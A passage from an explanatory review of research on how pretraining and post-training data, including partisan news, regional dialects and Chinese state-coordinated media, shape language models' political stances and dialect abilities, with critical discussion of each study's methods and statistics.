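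The choice of persona could change a rating considerably. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI, describes an editorial on tax reform that one left-wing persona rated −0.8, meaning strongly against higher taxes. A right-wing persona that favoured higher taxes rated it +0.5. Averaging such ratings may cancel out some of the personas' biases, but it cannot show which rating is correct.

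You and colleagues also compared C4's stances with those of two small models. The figures below are second-hand, from OwnYourAI's summary.

| Model | Correlation with C4 | p-value | Topics where model and corpus took the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.030 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.40 | 0.137 | 80% |

Only Llama's correlation is statistically significant, and with 15 topics its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. The last column is less impressive than it seems because, according to the same summary, C4 was supportive on 80% of the topics, so a model that agreed with every statement would also have matched it on 80%.

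The researchers then fine-tuned models for different "bias scenarios" and gave them the Political Compass test, according to the description of their code, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models* (2026). They conclude that bias in web text can carry over into a model's answers. However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on politically neutral text shifted scores about as much as fine-tuning on political text. A changed score after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself show that a model absorbed the politics of the new text.

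### Whether the match begins in pretraining

A model's political stances could come to match its data during pretraining or post-training. In the first version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues compared OLMo 2 at several stages. The base model's stances had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the pretraining corpus Dolma, and a later version's stances had a correlation of 0.93 with those in its preference data. Because the correlation was already high before post-training, they suggest that political stances form during pretraining.

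The base model took the same sides as the later versions but expressed most stances more weakly. Ceron and colleagues could not tell whether post-training had strengthened the stances or only made the answers more consistent. The base model's answers may also be unreliable. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research by Labat and colleagues, who found that base models' survey answers varied too much with the wording to reveal the models' bias.

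Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' stances and their post-training data, which fits the idea that pretraining matters more. But *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes models' preferences between countries mainly to post-training. The two results may be compatible, since a model could acquire its view of welfare from web pages in pretraining and its view of a foreign government from the people who judged its answers during post-training.

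*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites a finding by Weeber and colleagues that political post-training in English carried over into four other languages. A chatbot's slant in a smaller language such as Pashto could therefore come from English preference data, even if it happened to match the slant of Pashto news. A researcher who compared the chatbot only with the Pashto corpus would see a correlation and might wrongly conclude that the corpus caused the slant.

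### Preferences for outlets by name

Models also learn about news organisations themselves, such as which ones people regard as trustworthy. This could affect which articles a chatbot relies on when it searches the web. Khan, Amani and colleagues tested twelve mostly small models from 2024 and 2025 for preferences between news organisations in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026).

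In one set of experiments, models read two versions of a news story with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets, and chose which had higher journalistic standards. The test was repeated for every pair of outlets, with the order varied. A model that judged only the text should have chosen each outlet about half the time, but the larger models strongly preferred some outlets and mostly agreed on how to rank them.

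The preference depended partly on how the outlet's name appeared. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. The model apparently did not connect the account with the organisation. A local newspaper whose name rarely appears in training data might be at a similar disadvantage, although Khan and colleagues did not test this.

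Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage side by side. For each event, the model had to choose one of three articles, one from each side. They hid the outlets' names in one condition, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in three more.

Most models chose fewer right-leaning articles than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the outlets' names widened the gap. Swapping the names changed which articles the models picked, and they tended to select right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. They were therefore responding largely to the name rather than the article's politics. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

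A chatbot that mostly recommends left-leaning newspapers might favour left-wing arguments, or it might have learned that those newspapers are prestigious. A researcher who tested it only with the outlets' names visible could not tell which explanation was right.

Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining corpora for the origin of these preferences. They counted how often each outlet's name occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards", because a model might learn to associate the two. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

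This rules out one simple explanation but not the influence of training data in general. Counting a phrase does not separate praise from criticism, and a model may learn an outlet's reputation from many passages that never use the phrase. Post-training also seems to matter. Meta and DeepSeek each built one of the models on the same Llama base model, and the two had markedly different preferences. Since they shared their pretraining text, the difference must have arisen later. Khan and colleagues leave the underlying causes open.

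## Training experiments that change the news or the dialect in the data

A model's stances can match its training text without having come from it, especially when every available corpus leans the same way. A training experiment tests for a cause more directly. Researchers take two copies of one model, train them on different texts with the same settings, and give both the same test:

effect of the text = score after training on text A − score after training on text B

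The copies of the model share the same design, earlier training and test wording, so none of these can explain a difference between them. If the copy trained on left-wing newspapers gives more left-wing answers than the others, and the gap is too large to be chance, the newspapers caused it.

Chance can strongly affect the results, because training involves random choices such as the order of the texts. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating each run with several random seeds, but Rahman did not do so in the PashtoCorp ablation. The two sets of newspapers may also differ in subject and house style, so researchers cannot always attribute the change to the newspapers' politics.

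### Continued pretraining as a stand-in

Ideally, researchers would train both copies from scratch, but few have enough computing time. In a Norwegian experiment with models of 7 billion parameters, training one from scratch took 50,000 hours of processor time, while continuing to train an existing one (continued pretraining) took between 4,800 and 9,100. Most researchers therefore use continued pretraining.

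Further training an existing model on a news archive only approximates training a new model on news-heavy text. It may understate the effect of news, because the existing model has already learned from a great deal of other text and may change less than a new model would. It may also overstate the effect, because the archive comes last and the model may forget some of what it learned earlier.

### What newspapers added to a Norwegian model

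The Norwegian experiment used both methods. The government wanted to know how much publishers' texts contribute to language models before it designed a compensation scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared two corpora. The base corpus has 40 billion words, mostly from web pages, with some books and newspapers that the project could use freely. The extended corpus has 82 billion words and adds the books and newspapers that publishers control, along with more web text to keep the languages in proportion.

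The researchers trained one model on each corpus from scratch. They trained two more starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. All four runs had the same number of steps. Each total below is the sum of nine skill scores out of 100.

| Starting point | Base corpus | Extended corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 414.0 | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | +0.6% |

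The same additions made only about a tenth of the difference when the model started from Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extra text brings diminishing returns once a model has seen enough, or that Mistral had already trained on similar material. In either case, a small effect in continued pretraining does not show that the text would have a small effect on a model trained from scratch.

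To test newspapers separately, the researchers took the base model they had trained from scratch and continued its training on 9 billion words of publishers' newspapers. They did the same with books and several other selections, for 10,000 steps each.

| Skill | Base model | With newspapers | With books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.7 |
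| Sentiment | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.2 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 55.2 |
| Total | 414.0 | 440.4 | 427.3 |

Newspapers raised the total score by 6.4%, about twice as much as books did, while fiction alone lowered it by 1.4%. Most of the gain from newspapers came from the Norwegian language score, which covers comma placement, grammar correction and idioms. Editors correct commas and grammar before articles are published, so the model may mainly have learned the written standard better. Its scores for reading comprehension, reasoning and summarisation fell.

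Part of the gain over the base model could come from longer training, since no model was trained for the extra 10,000 steps on more of the base corpus. The comparison between newspapers and books is fairer because both had the same number of extra steps. The base corpus already contained 3.3 billion words of newspapers, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding more news.

Post-training the two from-scratch models on nearly 5,000 example instructions reduced the extended corpus's advantage from 6.7% to 2.9%.

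The experiment provides little evidence about dialect. Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk, and the training data had about 18 Bokmål documents for every Nynorsk one. The tests covered both standards, and the translation test included translating each into the other. But the published translation score combines six language pairs, so it does not show whether performance improved as much in Nynorsk as in Bokmål. None of the tests was about regional dialects.

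The researchers also did not measure political slant. Their fairness test covers biases involving race, religion, gender, occupation and similar attributes. They combined it with a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and training on newspapers lowered the combined score by 5.5 points. The newspaper model may have been more biased, more likely to repeat misconceptions, or both.

### How partisan text moved two older models

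Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, had already used continued pretraining to test for political slant. They assembled six corpora of roughly equal size. Three contained news, one each from outlets that AllSides rated as left, centre and right. The other three contained Reddit posts, one each from left-wing, right-wing and non-political forums. They used a classifier to remove text that looked hateful, because they wanted to know whether apparently clean text could also cause bias.

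They trained two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on each corpus. Their version of RoBERTa has only about 125 million parameters, so the experiment is now of limited use for understanding chatbots. It is still relevant to classifiers for smaller languages, which developers often build on models of this size.

Feng and colleagues placed each model on the Political Compass. RoBERTa predicts hidden words, so they gave it each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement". They then compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with the total for words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each proposition, and a second model classified the reply as agreement or disagreement. The second model matched human judgements on 97% of the replies with a clear stance, but 30 of the 110 replies checked had no clear stance.

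The left-leaning corpora generally moved the models towards the left and the right-leaning ones towards the right. The largest change that the researchers single out came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, out of a range from −10 to 10. Most changes were much smaller:

| Extra text for RoBERTa | Average change, social axis | Average change, economic axis |
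|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that news moved the economic score more because newspapers report more on the economy, while Reddit users argue more about social issues. But the averages are hard to interpret. The Reddit average is below 2.00 even though one of the three changes was 6.00, so it can't be the average size of the changes. The researchers may have let changes in opposite directions cancel out, in which case the averages understate how far the corpora moved the model.

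The average changes for news are also smaller than the change that rewording a single question caused in GPT-3.5. Feng and colleagues used the same question for every version of a model and found the answers moderately stable across seven wordings. The best evidence is therefore the direction of the changes. Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text can also move a compass score, but this effect would not explain why left-wing and right-wing text generally moved it in opposite directions.

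Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text were mostly further from the centre, which the researchers attribute to growing polarisation. However, the later part of each Reddit corpus had more posts than the earlier part, 2.3 times as many in the left-wing corpus and 1.5 times as many in the right-wing one, so the amount of text may explain some of the difference. Even when the researchers trained RoBERTa for longer and on a larger amount of partisan text, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score stayed well short of either end.

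### Similar accuracy but different errors

The researchers then trained five versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each version. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. The two hate-speech columns come from two versions of one dataset.

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech, "identity" | Hate speech, "demographic" | Misinformation |
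|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Left news | 88.8% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Left Reddit | 88.8% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Right news | 88.5% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| Right Reddit | 88.3% | 89.9% | 86.0% |

Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech differed by at most one point between the best and worst versions. The gap for misinformation was almost three points, and both right-leaning versions and the version trained on left-wing Reddit posts did significantly worse than the original RoBERTa.

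The classifiers differed more in which posts they got wrong. The next table compares the two versions trained on news. "Hate found" is recall on hateful posts, and "correct flags" is precision.

| Target of the post | Hate found, left news | Hate found, right news | Correct flags, left news | Correct flags, right news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 84.7% | 85.3% | 82.4% | 79.2% |
| Muslims | 85.1% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
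| LGBTQ+ people | 82.8% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Christians | 74.1% | 81.7% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Men | 70.9% | 76.6% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| White people | 72.2% | 72.6% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models do better on hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning ones on hate speech against dominant groups. The left-news version did better on posts about Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people because it wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, while both news versions found about the same share of the hate. The right-news version did better on Christians and men because it found more of the hate, without a higher share of wrong flags. A platform that used the left-news version would remove fewer harmless posts about minorities but leave up more abuse of Christians.

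The Reddit versions fit the conclusion less well. The one trained on right-wing posts had the lowest accuracy of the four partisan versions on hate speech against men, at 83.7%. Most differences in accuracy between versions were one or two points, and the researchers did not report whether the differences for individual groups were statistically significant.

In the misinformation test, Feng and colleagues compared accuracy on items from ten news outlets. They report that left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and that right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, the two left-leaning versions failed to flag a false item about Bernie Sanders and water prices in Flint, while the two right-leaning ones failed to flag a false item about Trump and crime.

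This pattern is based on small samples. The percentages for National Review fit a total of 27 items, so the gap between 96.3% and 92.6% would be a single item. The counts below are worked out from the percentages in the same way and combine five outlets on each side.

| Extra pretraining text | Correct on left-leaning outlets (of 607) | Correct on right-leaning outlets (of 222) |
|---|---|---|
| Left news | 531 (87.5%) | 203 (91.4%) |
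| Right news | 538 (88.6%) | 195 (87.8%) |
| Left Reddit | 524 (86.3%) | 199 (89.6%) |
| Right Reddit | 537 (88.5%) | 201 (90.5%) |

The versions trained on news follow the reported pattern, but they differ by just seven items on one side and eight on the other. Of the two Reddit versions, the right-leaning one did slightly better on both groups of outlets. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that partisan text can change which posts a hate-speech classifier gets wrong, but weaker evidence that such text makes a misinformation classifier favour its own side.

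Feng and colleagues suggest combining the predictions of models with different political slants. This raised balanced accuracy on misinformation detection to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single partisan model. But combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics. A fairer test would compare the mixed group with an equally large group of models trained only on one side's text.

### Newer models and the limits of the method

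*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as the RoBERTa model. The researchers trained one copy on political text from Wikipedia and another on matching text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. Each copy then debated users with different politics, and the researchers recorded how often it came to agree with the user. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right.

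The result suggests that a fairly modern model's slant can still change with its training text. The text was not news, however, and the two encyclopedias may differ in style as well as politics. Other researchers have used continued pretraining to test the influence of Chinese state news.

An experiment can show that training on a text changes a model's slant, but the slant of existing chatbots may still come from somewhere else. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B before and after post-training, using questions from a US election survey. It attributes their partisan pattern mainly to post-training. Base models answer surveys unreliably, so the comparison may understate what they learned in pretraining.

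### Standard and dialectal Arabic

Arabic suits experiments on dialect because its standard variety and its dialects differ greatly. News and schools use Modern Standard Arabic, while people speak regional dialects and often write them online. Classical Arabic is the language of older literature. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, trained a separate model from scratch on each of the three, and a fourth on all of them together. The models, called CAMeLBERT, predict hidden words, as RoBERTa does. All used the same tokenizer and trained for a million steps.

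The standard Arabic text came from three news collections (Arabic Gigaword, the Abu El-Khair corpus and OSIAN), Wikipedia and the web-crawl collection OSCAR. The dialect text came from sources such as telephone transcripts, text messages, tweets, online comments and song lyrics. The two sets of text therefore differed in whether the language was edited or informal, as well as in dialect.

Inoue and colleagues further trained the models on labelled examples for 12 tests, including finding names, labelling parts of speech, judging whether a post was positive or negative, and identifying a text's dialect. They also trained models on smaller portions of the standard corpus to see whether the amount of text mattered.

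| Pretraining text | Size | Standard tests | Dialect tests | Classical poetry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 107 GB | 83.4 | 74.2 | 79.7 |
| Standard, one half | 54 GB | 83.0 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Dialect | 54 GB | 80.1 | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| Standard, one sixteenth | 6 GB | 82.3 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Classical | 6 GB | 75.7 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| All three | 167 GB | 82.1 | 74.4 | 79.8 |

The amount of pretraining text had little effect on scores. Cutting the standard corpus to a sixteenth of its size lowered the average over all 12 tests from 79.2 to 78.6. Inoue and colleagues conclude that pretraining on the same variety as the test matters more than the amount of text. The poetry result supports this, since the classical model beat the full standard model with about an eighteenth as much text.

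The dialect tests support it less well. The standard model beat the dialect model on average, even though the dialect model had trained on the variety being tested. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that the standard model had the advantage of training on twice as much text. But a standard model trained on the same amount of text as the dialect model, 54 GB, still did better on the dialect tests, by 74.0 to 72.9.

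One possible reason is that the web pages in the "standard" corpus included some dialect. On average, only 1.1% of the words in the dialect tests were missing from the standard corpus, compared with 0.9% for the dialect corpus. Another is that the dialect corpus combined varieties from across the Arab world, so it may have had little text in any one of them. The models also had plenty of labelled dialect to learn from after pretraining, with at least 21,000 training sentences for each of the three dialect-identification tests in the dialect group. Dialect in the pretraining text might matter more for a developer with only a few hundred labelled examples.

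Adding dialect and classical text to the standard corpus raised the average on dialect tests by 0.2 points and lowered the average on standard tests by 1.3 points. A developer who looked only at the overall average would choose the model trained on the standard corpus alone.

### Understanding dialect and writing it

The Arabic models label text but do not hold conversations. A chatbot could understand a dialect well and still answer in the standard variety. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested how well models understand regional varieties of English and answer in them. They continued the pretraining of three models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties, including those of India, Jamaica, Nigeria and Hong Kong. The text came mostly from formal or semi-formal sources such as legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted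 broadcasts.

The models then went through ordinary instruction tuning with no dialect data. The table shows their scores at each stage on a test of recognising British and American English and on GLUE, a general test of understanding standard English.

| Model and test | Original | After regional text | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, recognising varieties | 56.4 | 61.3 | 64.9 |
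| Llama 3.1 8B, recognising varieties | 38.9 | 40.6 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, recognising varieties | 59.4 | 35.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |

The regional text helped two of the models recognise varieties and made the third much worse at it. All three lost 6 to 12 points on GLUE, probably because of forgetting, and instruction tuning restored only part of this loss. Llama's biggest gain in recognising varieties came from instruction tuning on standard English. It may have learned to answer the test's questions properly, in which case its earlier scores understated its ability to recognise dialects.

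Even after training on regional text, the models used almost no dialect features in their answers until Painter and colleagues fine-tuned them on example answers in dialect. A program made these examples by applying known grammatical features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English to answers in standard English.

Two annotators familiar with each variety then compared answers from versions of Llama without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they judged the version with dialect fine-tuning more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British. For Australian English the figure was 48%, no better than chance. The annotators often disagreed with one another, especially about Australian English.

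Answers written in dialect can sound unnatural. A version of Qwen, for example, wrote of advice that fitted "me core values", putting a Northern British "me" into a phrase from corporate English. Painter and colleagues also tried rewarding models for each dialect feature that a classifier detected in their answers. Judges found the method that earned the most reward the least dialectal, so a developer who relied on automatic feature counts would have picked the wrong model.

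Every model with dialect fine-tuning had first trained on the regional corpus, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier training was necessary. The corpus may also have been too small to change how a model writes, since it had only 20 million tokens and a modern pretraining corpus has trillions.

Learning to write dialect may help a model recognise it. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on artificial conversations in nine English dialects. The model's accuracy at identifying the dialect of real texts from the International Corpus of English rose from 38.9% to 58.3%.

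## State-controlled news and answers about governments

Newspapers in a democracy compete, so a large corpus usually contains several political views. A government that controls its press can have many outlets print the same message and keep criticism out of all of them. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such text from a web corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. They conducted six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

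### Matching web pages to government scripts

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends articles to newspapers for publication. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from government scripts. Some of the researchers had identified these articles in an earlier project. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

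They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl that has about 189 million Chinese documents. For each pair of documents, they compared all the sequences of five consecutive words. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the similarity score is:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Suppose a scripted article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120. The score is 120 / 600, or 0.2, which was the minimum for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check this threshold. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one thought 86% involved copying and the other thought 95%.

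About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate as the whole corpus. Pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The overall figure therefore understates how much state wording there is in the text about Chinese politics that a model is trained on.

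The researchers also say 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven, because they identified Wikipedia pages by web address but state-coordinated text by wording, which also picks up copies on other sites. When they matched Wikipedia articles by wording too, the ratio fell to about 12.

A match shows only that two documents share wording. Both may have copied a third source, and a page that quoted a long passage to criticise it would also match. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or shapes. When Waight and colleagues repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main evening television news, more pages matched, although these sources also include ordinary news.

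### Why blocking news sites would leave most of it

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a Chinese government address or from any of 3,383 Chinese news sites on the researchers' list. The ten websites with the most matches include those of Xinhua and China's cabinet, but also those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Together they account for about 21,000 documents, less than 1% of the total.

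Many of the matched pages contain a passage of state wording among unrelated material, and most are not reprints. Waight and colleagues suggest that crawlers collect some of this text from newspapers that must carry the scripts, but that more of it comes from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet. One of the researchers, Brandon Stewart, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

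This is a problem for developers who want to remove state news with a blocklist. Blocking every site on the researchers' list would leave 87.8% of the matched documents and 92.4% of all Chinese documents. State-coordinated wording would fall from 1.64% of the corpus to about 1.56% (1.64 × 87.8 / 92.4). The blocklist would also remove roughly 37 other documents for every matched one. The list probably misses some government and news sites, so a more complete one might remove more, but it would have to be much better to change the result.

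Removing duplicates does not solve the problem either. CulturaX was already deduplicated, but a page that mixes a copied passage with other text does not count as a duplicate. A developer could instead filter by wording, using the study's matching method, but this requires a collection of the government's scripts, which researchers have for China but may not have for most other countries. No filter can supply the critical articles that censors kept from being published.

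A source audit limited to documents from known government and news sites would have missed seven in eight of the matched pages.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Unlike CulturaX, the training text of commercial models is not public, and their developers might have filtered out state news. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether the models had memorised any of it. They used a statistical method to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

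To allow for small differences, they counted how many characters they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the continuation into the real ending, then divided by the length of the longer text. They treated a continuation as memorised if the result was below 0.4. For example, if the longer text had 20 characters and the continuation needed six changes, the score would be 0.3.

Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half of the memorised phrases still counted as memorised.

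A model might complete a slogan simply because it can end in only one way. To test this, the researchers took a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents and calculated the entropy of each opening, a measure of how varied its endings were:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an opening's occurrences that have a given ending, so an opening that always continues the same way has an entropy of zero. Entropy was zero for 44% of the ordinary web phrases but only 6% of the state-coordinated ones. The state-coordinated phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorisation a better explanation.

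The researchers also tried longer passages, choosing three consecutive sentences from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages, including a report of an interest-rate cut and several messages of condolence from Xi, such as those after a plane fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. Such messages vary little between disasters, so a model could have put one together from others like it.

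These tests are good evidence that the developers did not filter out all state wording. They do not show how much of it the models were trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that were repeated often. They also do not show that anyone crawled a state newspaper, since the same phrases appear on many other sites.

### Separating the script from its topic and language

The next study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

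| Extra training text | Chinese | From China's controlled press | Matched to the scripts by broad topic and year | Written from a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from CulturaX | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unscripted news | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scripted news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers needed the other two copies to tell whether the scripted copy's answers changed because of the scripts or because it was trained on more Chinese text. The copy trained on web pages shows the effect of more Chinese text in general. The copy trained on unscripted news adds the effect of a controlled press, with its usual subjects and style. The scripted and unscripted articles came from the same group of 46 newspapers, and the researchers paired them by broad topic, year and length, so the remaining difference between the copies trained on them should come mostly from the scripts.

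All the copies then received the same instruction tuning, mostly in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether a copy's answer was more favourable to China than that of a base model, which had the same instruction tuning but no extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, the copy's answer should have been more favourable about half the time.

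After only 6,400 training examples, the copy trained on scripts was more favourable than the base model almost 80% of the time. The other two copies also became more favourable, but less so. Part of the change therefore came from Chinese text in general, and the scripts added to it.

The copies' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" fit this order. The base model and the web-page copy answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripts also answered no and called China a democracy. Not all answers fit the order. When asked whether local elections in China were fair, the web-page copy gave an answer almost as positive as the script-trained copy's, and described the electoral system as multi-party.

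The pairing by topic was also rough. The researchers merged 110 topics into broad groups such as "local politics", so a script about a national policy could be paired with a report on a village dispute. Some of the apparent effect of scripting may come from these differences in subject. The true effect could also be larger than the measured one, because the researchers used a statistical method to identify scripts, and any scripts it missed would have been counted as unscripted articles.

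The published confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

### A small model as a stand-in for commercial ones

In the reports that Nature published with the paper, one referee objected to this experiment. The referee wrote that it was no surprise the model's answers changed, because it had trained on almost nothing but propaganda, while commercial models learn from huge, varied corpora in which government text is a small fraction.

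Waight and colleagues replied that state wording is not a small fraction of the text about Chinese leaders and institutions. They added that two of the three copies had trained on other text, and that instruction tuning came afterwards, so the scripts were not the last training data. They agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training, and described the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

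The point about instruction tuning answers only part of the objection, because the scripts still came after all of the model's original pretraining, which could exaggerate their effect. The researchers acknowledge this in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science website Good Authority, and advise caution in interpreting the result.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. Translating the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese reduced the effect, which suggests that post-training in a language can partly offset what a model learned from that language's news.

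### Asking the same question in two languages

The scripted text affected the Llama model's answers most in Chinese. The effect was also strong in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in English. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers should also be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking them the same question in both languages.

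They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, which kept the raters from seeing which answer was originally in Chinese. Some pairs were in English and others in Chinese, in case translation itself made answers sound warmer or colder. The questions included whether Xi is a dictator and whether China's legislature is a "rubber stamp".

Nine research assistants who were fluent in Chinese rated answers from GPT-3.5. On questions about China, they picked the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, though they tended to pick the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English answer on others.

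The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems, with a slightly different set of questions:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap, so greater capability did not seem to reduce it. There was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese state media cover those governments more favourably than English-language media do.

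The fifth study used questions that people had actually written, because real users do not usually ask whether someone is a dictator. It took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the models tested were again more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers added the websites after a referee pointed out that WildChat users had volunteered their conversations and might be unusual. The websites have a different group of users, but those users wrote their questions for other people, not a chatbot. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users asked for information or an opinion in only 29 and for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, in 46. Slanted text could therefore reach readers who never used the chatbot.

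A Chinese company's model can differ from an American one by more than this. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions in both languages. Governments can therefore affect models in ways other than influencing the training text, and these may matter more where the government also regulates the developer.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

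The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries where at least 70% of a national language's speakers live, such as Turkmenistan for Turkmen and Finland for Finnish. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

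The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models' answers were sometimes less favourable in the national language. The researchers suggest that competition between news outlets encourages negative reporting.

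This result is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that people write more favorably about their own country. If that were the whole cause, answers in Finnish or Danish should also have been more favorable to Finland or Denmark.

The correlation across 37 countries could have other causes. All six countries in the freest group are Nordic or Baltic, while the six in the least free group include Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Vietnam. The groups differ in wealth, region and how much text they have online. For instance, a model that writes a language poorly might give vague answers, which could look favourable compared with a detailed, critical answer in English.

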